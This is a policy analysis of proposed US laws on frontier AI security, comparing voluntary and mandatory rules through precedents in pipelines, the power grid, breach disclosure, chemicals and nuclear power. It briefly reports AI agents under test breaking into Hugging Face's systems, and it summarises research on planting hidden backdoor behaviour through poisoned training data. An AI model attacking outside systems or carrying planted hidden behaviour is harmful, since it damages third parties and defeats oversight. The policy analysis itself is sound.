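| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years |
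| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Optional | Required within 180 days |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Licensed assessors | For every developer that needs a framework | Only for very large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
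| End date | Three years for the main rules and the preemption | None |

A safety group objected that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The minimum requirements, faster reporting and emergency orders partly meet that objection. But the sponsors also left out two useful parts of the draft, which were protection for employees who reported violations and $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, which would have supervised the assessors.

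The June draft's definition of a critical safety incident also included any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", which might have covered a successful jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act instead covers actual catastrophic harm and some kinds of deception by a model. Under this narrower definition, the department would receive far fewer minor reports, but it might also learn later about a weakness that many people could exploit.

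The June draft also called for the GAO to audit, within a year, how developers protect the weights of highly capable models and whether that protection is enough to prevent theft. The GAO's report would have included recommendations for Congress.

Such an audit could show how close the leading companies are to SL3 or SL4, and would help Congress decide what a minimum standard should require. But the draft gave the GAO no new power to inspect private companies, so the result might have depended on what the companies chose to show. They would have had some reason to cooperate, because the GAO could have kept their details confidential and published only general findings. The FRONTIER Act does not include an audit, although one would fit easily alongside the assessments.

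### Shutting models down, and a duty of care

Representatives Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would fill a practical gap in the FRONTIER Act by requiring developers to keep the ability to stop every copy of a model they control. An order to suspend a model works only if the developer can do this. That ability would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, but only once somebody had noticed the agents.

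A Senate discussion draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would give AI developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Unlike under the FRONTIER Act, a court could find a company's security unreasonable even if the company had followed its own plan. The company could also have to pay damages much larger than a fixed fine.

Much would depend on whom the duty protected. A duty to a product's users might not help a company like Hugging Face, whose systems the agents attacked, or people harmed by someone who stole a model. It would also be hard to prove that a stolen model had caused a particular attack. The meaning of "reasonable" security would be as uncertain as it was in SB 1047.

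### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leaked bill would not require organisations that evaluate developers to have a government licence. It would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

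The critics have a good case for licensing evaluators. If anyone can be an evaluator, a developer can look for a lenient one, and the government cannot discipline a careless evaluator by revoking its licence. Licensing could worsen the shortage of evaluators, but the government could deal with that by issuing temporary licences or starting with the largest developers.

The case for making the government go to court first is stronger. Had it needed to do so in June, a judge would have made it produce its evidence against Anthropic's models. But a court might take days to act while a dangerous model was already causing harm. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first to avoid that delay. A compromise would let the secretary act immediately but require a judge to approve the order within a few days.

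Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That reply does not address the objections to unlicensed evaluators or the limits on blocking a model. Anthropic would have to obey any law Congress passed, so it has an interest in a mild one, but it has also asked for rules that would bind it more tightly than the current federal promises do.

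### Punishing the thieves

H.R. 8283 would instead penalise foreign thieves, without requiring developers to improve their security. This appeals to legislators who see the companies as victims, and it avoids burdening American businesses. Penalties might deter a foreign company that wants to keep doing business with the United States, but they are much less likely to deter an intelligence service. The government would also have to identify the thief first, and even a successful penalty would not get the weights back. The bill could complement the FRONTIER Act but could not replace it.

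### How far the bills have got

The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), still showed no further action in early September. Neither committee appears to have amended or approved it since. The June draft remained a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has largely superseded its rules for frontier developers.

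Other AI bills have moved a little further. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and the number of competing proposals may be one reason for the slow progress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly.

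Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may help a new version. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that these gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act already has supporters in both parties, so its sponsors could reintroduce it with few changes. They could also use the delay to settle what the minimum requirements must contain and whether companies can be fined for failing to meet them.

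## What happened when other industries moved from voluntary to mandatory security rules?

Other industries have tried most of the approaches now before Congress. Voluntary programmes did worst where no outsider could check or punish a company, and best in nuclear power, where a regulator could shut a plant down. Binding rules made companies take steps they had put off, but there is little evidence on whether attacks succeeded less often. The chemical and nuclear programmes dealt mainly with pollution and accidents rather than attackers, so they are better evidence of how companies respond to rules than of which defences work.

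| Industry | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Voluntary guidelines from 2011; binding directives from 2021 | Operators had to review their defences; no public figures on attacks |
| Power grid | Binding cybersecurity standards, approved in 2008 | Fines for many violations; effect on attacks unknown |
| Companies holding personal data | State laws on disclosing breaches, 2003 to 2018 | A small fall in identity theft in some studies, none in another |
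| Chemicals | Voluntary programme from 1989; outside certification from 2005 | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |
| Nuclear power | Industry inspections from 1979, alongside a regulator | Safer plants, though regulation also became stricter |

### Pipelines

By 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been able to regulate pipeline security for about two decades but had relied mostly on voluntary guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*. TSA published guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018, but GAO found that the revision left out parts of NIST's general cybersecurity framework and that TSA had no documented process for keeping the guidelines up to date. TSA also had few people to check on companies. Its pipeline branch had one full-time position in 2014 and six in 2018, according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight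 isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

In May 2021 criminals put ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, on the business systems of Colonial Pipeline. The company carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The attackers had used an old remote-access account without two-factor login, a defence that RAND includes even in SL1, its lowest security level. According to GAO, Colonial disconnected some pipeline control systems to protect them. Fuel stopped flowing for several days. Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA security review.

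TSA issued its first binding directive three weeks later, according to PubK, a legal news service. It required operators of the most important pipelines to compare their security with the voluntary guidelines and report any gaps. In July a second directive required them to adopt specific protective measures, plan for recovering from an attack and review the design of their defences every year. GAO considered the directives important because the guidelines left out key protective measures.

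Operators complained that the July directive was too prescriptive. It set short deadlines for particular measures, some of which suited office computers better than the older equipment that runs pumps and valves. Updating that equipment can mean stopping the pipeline. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to require results, such as preventing an attack on the office network from spreading to the pipeline's controls. Each operator now proposes a plan for achieving them, TSA decides whether to approve it, and the operator has to test whether it works.

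TSA has not published figures showing whether attackers succeed less often, but its directives at least forced operators to carry out reviews they could previously postpone. Having the power to regulate is not enough, since TSA had it for two decades and used it only after a disaster.

Like the EU's code of practice, the 2022 version lets companies choose their own measures, which makes it the better model for AI. But someone has to judge each plan, and GAO told Congress in 2021 that TSA still needed more staff, PubK reports. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, but each would be harder to supervise because the likely attackers include foreign intelligence services as well as criminals.

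### The power grid

American electricity companies followed voluntary reliability rules until a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Power lines had touched overgrown trees, and a software fault had silenced the alarms in a control room. Hackers were not responsible. In 2005 Congress authorised binding reliability rules, including some on cybersecurity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which grew out of the industry's voluntary body, writes and enforces them, and a federal regulator approves them.

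The regulator approved the first full set of cybersecurity standards in January 2008, more than four years after the blackout. That delay is tolerable for equipment that lasts for decades, but it would matter more in AI, where four years is roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The early security standards for the power grid protected "critical" assets but let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009, NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, pointed out that only 31% of the companies that answered a survey had identified even one. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power station. AI companies have similar freedom to decide which of their models are dangerous enough to need stronger security. The early grid standards suggest that a binding rule can achieve little if companies decide when it applies to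 them.

Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, but most have been much smaller. In 2019 NERC fined one company a then-record $10 million for 127 violations. The fines show that the rules are enforced to some extent, but a large number of violations could mean either poor security or thorough inspections.

Critics say that utilities began to focus on passing audits rather than stopping attackers. An auditor can easily check whether someone reviewed a list of users by the deadline, but not whether that person would have noticed an intruder. The early standards also exempted much of the equipment with older kinds of network connection, so a company could avoid the rules by not modernising. An AI regulator could reduce the focus on audits by using penetration tests, which a company cannot pass with good paperwork alone.

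Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but American utilities had no similar blackouts. This is only weak evidence that the standards worked, because Russia was in conflict with Ukraine and had much less reason to cut off power in the United States. AI developers cannot count on the same restraint, because cutting off another country's power risks retaliation, whereas a state that secretly copies a model might never be caught.

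### Data-breach notification laws

California's data-breach law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Like much of California's SB 53, these laws mainly require disclosure. Companies must tell people when someone may have obtained their personal information. Supporters expected customers to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies to improve their security to avoid embarrassment and expense.

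Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared states that adopted disclosure laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. They measured identity theft using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and controlled for differences between states, national trends, and factors such as unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 5.7%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 10%.

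The effect may be small because customers and companies often failed to react. Romanosky and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint used the free credit monitoring they were offered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profit had risen by 47%. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

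Later studies disagree about whether the laws prevented breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found a significant fall. They also found that companies covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

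Breaches are hard to count because a disclosure law leads to more of them being reported. The recorded number can therefore rise even while security improves, which might explain why Vaaler and Greenwood found no benefit. But this bias does not explain why they also found that an early fall in identity theft did not last.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured a security practice directly, by tracking how up to date the web server software was at 213,810 companies. California's disclosure law had a small effect. It led companies based there to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of only about ten days by one estimate.

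*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) found that basic notification requirements reduced identity-theft reports by about 3% to 5%, while requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches increased identity-theft reports by about 5%. The larger reduction from notifying regulators is the most useful result for AI, because it supports sending incident reports to an agency that can investigate, as the EU's code and the FRONTIER Act do. The increase under the broader disclosure laws suggests defining an incident narrowly enough that officials and customers do not get hundreds of trivial warnings.

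The comparison has limits. Someone whose bank details leak can close the account, but the public can do very little to protect itself after a thief copies a model. The statistical method will not carry over either, because these researchers could compare 50 states and thousands of breaches, while there are only about a dozen frontier developers and no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights from any of them.

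### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole American chemical industry suffered, and in 1989 its main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to keep reducing pollution, for example, but did not say by how much. A board member described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

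King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American factories must file by law on their releases of many toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's pollution with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business.

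Companies that polluted more than similar businesses were more likely to join the programme. After it began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that depends on companies joining or leaving during the period, so they are more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their pollution more carefully.

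King and Lenox think the main cause was opportunism. Membership made careless companies look like careful ones, which reduced the pressure on them to improve. The programme also aimed to protect the industry's reputation, and a company can improve its reputation without reducing pollution. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation, since Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less harm to other companies after it began.

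A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that dirtier companies were more likely to join. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that the programme reduced accidents. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages a company's own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

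Model theft hurts an AI developer, so voluntary efforts may go some way towards preventing it. But others bear some of the harm if someone uses the stolen model in an attack, or if the developer's own agents break into another company during a test. Voluntary promises are least likely to be enough in these cases.

In 2002 an industry representative answered criticism of Responsible Care by pointing to a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 Responsible Care also required members to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on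 accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

The certifiers checked companies' management systems, not whether pollution fell to a particular level. AI audits could have the same weakness if they only check whether a developer follows its own framework. AI security is also harder to judge from outside. King and Lenox could test the industry's claims because the law required every large plant to publish comparable figures, but AI developers publish nothing similar about how well they protect their weights.

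### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest case for self-regulation. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, regularly visit and grade each plant, and company heads learn how their plants compare. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the industry's insurer uses them when setting premiums, so companies pay more to insure plants with bad grades.

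Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

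INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It dealt with few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so they could share what they learned without helping a rival take their customers. They also had a strong common interest, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Most importantly, the NRC could order a plant to close. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

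Peer pressure sometimes failed even under these conditions. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. King's later research, summarised in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, found that effective programmes in other industries also relied on impartial checks and outside pressure, which can come from campaign groups as well as the threat of regulation.

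Frontier AI also has few companies, and they share a reputation, so a body like INPO could work for them. But they compete fiercely, and Anthropic would be reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its security, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors. It would also need the backing of a regulator, which the EU has but the United States does not.

Inspectors would have less evidence to work with at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. Reactors change slowly and produce regular warning signs, such as unplanned shutdowns, that INPO can count and compare. An AI developer can change its systems every week, and a theft may leave no sign. Inspectors would have to rely on simulated attacks and repeat them often.

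Accidents also differ from attacks because attackers can study the inspectors' methods and look for ways around them. In the nuclear industry, the NRC, rather than INPO, oversees protection against attackers. It specifies the kind of armed attack that a plant must be able to resist, and regularly tests the guards with mock assaults. Its rules do not require plants to defend against an attack by a foreign enemy of the United States, which is the government's job. A similar division for AI would make developers responsible for stopping criminals and insiders, with the government helping to defend them against the most capable states.

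## Would mandates make AI developers more secure than voluntary commitments?

Mandates would probably improve security most at the developers that now promise least. It is less clear how much they would add at the leading companies, which already have many defences and face attackers that few private companies could stop. No study settles the question. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared security rules in American industries including health care, defence contracting and payment cards. It rated government-enforced standards highest for security and self-regulation lowest, but these ratings are judgements, because the industries publish too little data on their security to show which system works best.

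### The case for binding rules

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, asking Congress to “empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards” (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories, who include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, argue that voluntary transparency reaches “only as far as tech companies will allow”, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their commitments. They also ask for mandatory independent audits, and for federal rules that let states demand more.

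The request goes further than one the same group made in May. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) urged the president to move from voluntary oversight towards "structured pre-deployment assurance", or organised checks before a model is released.

Public Citizen's July letter to Congress focused on who takes the risks and who suffers from them. OpenAI designed the test, set the models' objectives and controlled the safeguards, but Hugging Face suffered the attack. The signatories want “safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill”. Their argument is strongest for break-ins like this one, because the victims had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and weaker for theft, because a developer whose weights are stolen is also a victim. Neither coalition discusses the theft of weights or proposes a particular level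 of security.

### The case for voluntary standards

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, study how to keep models free of secret changes, such as hidden behaviour an attacker plants through the training data. They want NIST to write security standards “without imposing rigid mandates”. The standards would have three levels, modelled on RAND's SL3 to SL5, and NIST would start with the lowest. Each company could choose protections that suit its risks, and federal agencies could use the standards when deciding which AI systems to buy.

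One good reason for this caution is that some of the necessary defences do not exist. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the models they tested. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if the developer of a very large model filtered out 99.9% of such material, an attacker could still succeed by poisoning about 0.0003% of the training text. They know of no technique that detects some kinds of poisoned data, so developers could not comply with a law that required them to keep it all out.

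Banerjee and Aarne think companies are unlikely to pay for enough research on their own. They want government teams to carry out simulated attacks on developers, starting with volunteers. By the third year, these tests could become mandatory for companies that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. Their proposal supports trying voluntary standards first and leaves room for a mandate once the methods work.

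The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, also wants to build on what companies already do. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that “securing frontier AI doesn't require starting over” and that established practices such as access controls, monitoring and simulated attacks still apply but need updating (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The Forum also wants clearer antitrust guidance. Its members had discussed how to identify distillation, but fear of antitrust law had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

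Meserole said the testimony was not meant to advocate particular policies, so it is not an argument against legislation. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, raised the usual objection to relying on voluntary action. Anthropic had warned the government and other companies about Mythos before any wider release, but Magaziner said the country was “crossing our fingers” that the next developer would do the same.

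### The case for government help

A third group thinks the main problem is that no company can stop a determined state alone, and that the argument about mandates misses this. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls developers' security “a national security responsibility, not a private business decision”. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that the government should treat AI labs as “strategic national assets”. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* applies the argument to models that companies use internally, which may be the most valuable to steal.

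Supporters of this view want the government to supply what companies cannot buy. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends sharing intelligence and security expertise. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) extend its partnerships with industry to AI developers and data centres, to help them detect threats. It also proposes a small, highly secure facility for running models, which would show what the strictest protections cost. Another essay in War on the Rocks recommends a permanent centre where companies and agencies could exchange classified warnings. It says a presidential memorandum has already given agencies 120 days to build partnerships on threat intelligence, staff vetting, simulated attacks and data-centre security.

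Some of this help has begun. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI companies and that foreign intelligence services were “actively targeting” them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Four days earlier the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, as Faisal (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

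The report supports the claim that leading developers need help, but a company has to accept the help and act on it. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) found in surveys of executives that faster security clearances, technical assistance and information sharing did little to make companies spend more on security. Such help could still make their existing spending more effective.

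Companies may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a spy agency. At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them for surveillance. The NSA did this with a flaw called EternalBlue, which hostile hackers later exploited. A partnership would need a firm rule that the agency tells a developer about every flaw it finds in the developer's systems.

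### Why a company might spend too little

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, published a model of security spending in 2002 that helps to explain the case for mandates. It uses three numbers: *p*, the chance that someone attacks; *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more; and *L*, the company's loss if it does. The expected loss is *p* × *v* × *L*. If the company spends an extra amount *z*, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*, and the company's net gain is:

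(*v* − *S*) × *p* × *L* − *z*

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should stop when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for how spending reduces risk. For both, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that a company can never be completely secure, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), where both taught.

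The original model counts only the company's own loss. In later work for the Department of Homeland Security, Gordon and colleagues added externalities, meaning harm that falls on others. When *L* includes everyone's losses, the amount worth spending goes up.

Suppose a company could cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 4% by spending $200 million on security. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $10 billion. The table shows the result and what happens if two of the assumptions change.

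| Assumption | Loss from a theft | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company counts only its own loss | $2 billion | $120 million | −$80 million |
| Society counts all losses | $10 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| Company has more to lose | $5 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
| Security cuts the risk only to 9%; society counts all losses | $10 billion | $100 million | −$100 million |

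In the first case the company declines to pay for the security, although society would gain three times its cost. The 37% ceiling leads to the same conclusion, because it limits the company's spending to $74 million for its own benefit but about $370 million for society's.

A company could estimate only the $200 million with much confidence. No theft is on public record, so nobody knows how likely one is or how much a given set of defences would reduce the chance. The loss to society could be almost nothing if the thief wanted a cheap chatbot, or far more than $10 billion if the thief used the model to make a biological weapon.

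Even the company's own loss from a breach is uncertain. Gordon and colleagues found that firms of all kinds had trouble estimating it in advance. For an AI developer, the loss depends partly on how quickly rivals catch up. Meserole told the House subcommittee that similar foreign models used to appear 12 to 18 months after the leading American ones, but that the gap had shrunk to about four to six months. If that is right, a stolen model loses its commercial value sooner.

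The security in the example is worth buying if a theft would cost more than $3.3 billion. A company that would lose more than that would buy it without a law. If the total loss to society were below $3.3 billion, nobody should buy it. The model therefore supports a mandate only if the company would lose less than that amount, society would lose more, and the required measures work.

It also shows how large a penalty would have to be. The fine would need to exceed $80 million if every offender were caught, and $160 million if only half were. Both amounts are far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act's daily fines could reach $160 million in less than six months. A grant of slightly more than $80 million would also persuade the company, and executives told Gordon and colleagues that grants, cost sharing and tax breaks would do most to make them spend more.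 But taxpayers would then be paying some of the world's richest companies to protect their own property.

There is some evidence that companies ignore harm to others. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave it little or no weight when deciding how much to spend on security. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, warned that this can make underinvestment rational for a private company. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, sees “a clear market failure” in AI companies' defences against states. However, nobody can say how large the shortfall is without better estimates of the losses.

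Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas a spy agency chooses its targets and how hard to try. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. Against such an attacker, Gordon and Loeb's model often recommends too little spending, and a defender can rationally spend as much as the entire potential loss. AI developers may therefore have reason to spend more than that model recommends for their own sake, even without counting the harm to others.

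### Keeping rules up to date

Critics of mandates argue that attacks and models change faster than regulations. One example is the Department of Homeland Security's rules for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists. Mitch and colleagues report that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant. In 2023 the department's legal authority to enforce the rules expired.

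Supporters of mandates reply that a rule can specify the result and let each company choose its methods, as the EU's code of practice and the rewritten pipeline directive do. But a regulator then has to judge each company's plan.

Many important defences change slowly. When auditors examined American defence contractors in 2019, they found companies without multifactor login, a basic and well-known protection. Even a ten-year-old rule requiring it would have helped. The objection that rules become outdated is much stronger against detailed rules for SL5, where some of the technology is still experimental, than against a minimum standard near SL3.

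### Audits and paperwork

Audits can reward box-ticking, as critics of the power grid's rules complained, and can miss real weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite researchers who tested the automated scanners used in certifying payment-card security and found that some did not reliably detect known flaws. Businesses could therefore receive certificates despite serious weaknesses.

But relying on a company's word has worked worse. American health regulators once depended mainly on organisations' assessments of their own security. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations, including missing safeguards for electronic patient records. The Pentagon had a similar experience with defence contractors, which had vouched for their own compliance, and it now requires outside assessments for many contracts. In both cases, auditors found gaps the organisations had not reported,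 although this doesn't show that the audits stopped attacks.

Simulated attacks test security better than paperwork does. Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools against American military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise showed that existing defences were inadequate and helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

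A badly chosen rule could also make a company less secure. Gordon and colleagues show that if a company has a fixed security budget and already spends it well, a rule that moves money to other measures reduces its protection. Frontier developers can usually raise their budgets, but they cannot quickly hire more people who know how to stop a foreign intelligence service. If the experts they already have spend their time preparing for audits, the company may become less secure even if it spends more on security.

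### Secrecy

Everyone in this debate accepts that some details should stay secret. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of simulated attacks so that attackers could not use them as a guide, and would share only anonymous lessons with other developers. Companies left to themselves keep much more secret. They generally do not disclose what they invest in security, according to *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, and found that their disclosures before the breaches were mostly standard phrases.

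Secrecy also lets companies spend too little on security. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, clients cannot see how much a firm spends on protecting them, so firms spend less than would be best for everyone. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by making firms bear the losses from attacks on their clients.

A minimum security standard that inspectors check in private does not require a company to publish its defences. The danger of helping attackers is therefore a reason to limit public disclosure, but a poor argument against such a standard.

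### Competition

Strict security slows research, so a careful developer could fall behind its rivals. Mitch and colleagues point out that this can discourage every company from investing in security, even if all of them would prefer it to be better. They cite former employees of leading developers who described security as lax because the companies feared slowing down. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up its own development, and calls for independent oversight.

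A common rule would put rivals under the same restrictions. It would also make each company's spending benefit society more, because the $200 million in the example may achieve almost nothing if a thief can steal from a less careful rival instead.

One argument against mandates is that competition can also reward security, because banks and government agencies want suppliers they can trust. That works only if customers can tell which developer is more secure, and they usually can't. Another is that American rules might help Chinese developers that don't face similar ones. But a Chinese competitor would gain far more from stealing an American model than from a rule that delayed American developers by a few weeks.

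Mandates could hurt small companies more than large ones. For example, small American health-care providers struggled to complete legally required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. A law can reduce this problem by exempting small developers from most duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. The evidence that competition weakens AI security is limited, and comes largely from former employees and from companies that may want rules to bind their rivals.

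### Expertise in government

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of a frontier developer's proposal for regulation, found that most of what the proposal would need to work did not exist. The proposal detailed how federal law would override state law but was much less specific about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would assess the companies. The think tank concluded that policymakers would have to do much of this work themselves.

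Regulators also struggle to keep enough staff. The federal office that enforces health-data security covers more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60. A programme that approves cloud services for federal use became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services instead. An AI regulator with too few experts could likewise delay useful products or approve weak security plans.

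Frontier AI has only about a dozen major developers, so a small expert team could inspect them all. The government already has some of the experts it would need. Meserole praised the expertise that CAISI had built up in testing models, and the NSA knows more than any company about how foreign states attack. Neither has all the skills needed, so a regulator would need staff from both or a legal right to their help.

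Voluntary standards also require expertise, because NIST has to know what to recommend. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to start with a modest standard and fund the staff to enforce it. Waiting for the expertise could take a long time, since agencies have little reason to hire inspectors until they have a standard to enforce.

### Promises and the threat of law

Some voluntary systems have worked because companies feared something worse. Nuclear operators, for example, knew the government could close their plants. In the electricity industry, the body that wrote the voluntary rules found that some companies did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for legal powers to enforce its standards, according to Mitch and colleagues.

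The payment-card industry is a partial exception. Its members created their own security standards and enforce them without a government regulator. The standards include detailed requirements, but a business can use an alternative if it shows that the result is the same. The industry could regulate itself this way because one careless business can expose the whole payment system to fraud.

AI developers cannot put similar pressure on one another, because none needs a rival's permission to sell a model. The federal government could create such pressure by buying only from developers that meet a security standard. Mitch and colleagues place this approach between a mandate and self-regulation. It would avoid forcing every developer to comply, but it would not affect a company willing to give up federal business, and too strict a standard might drive suppliers away.

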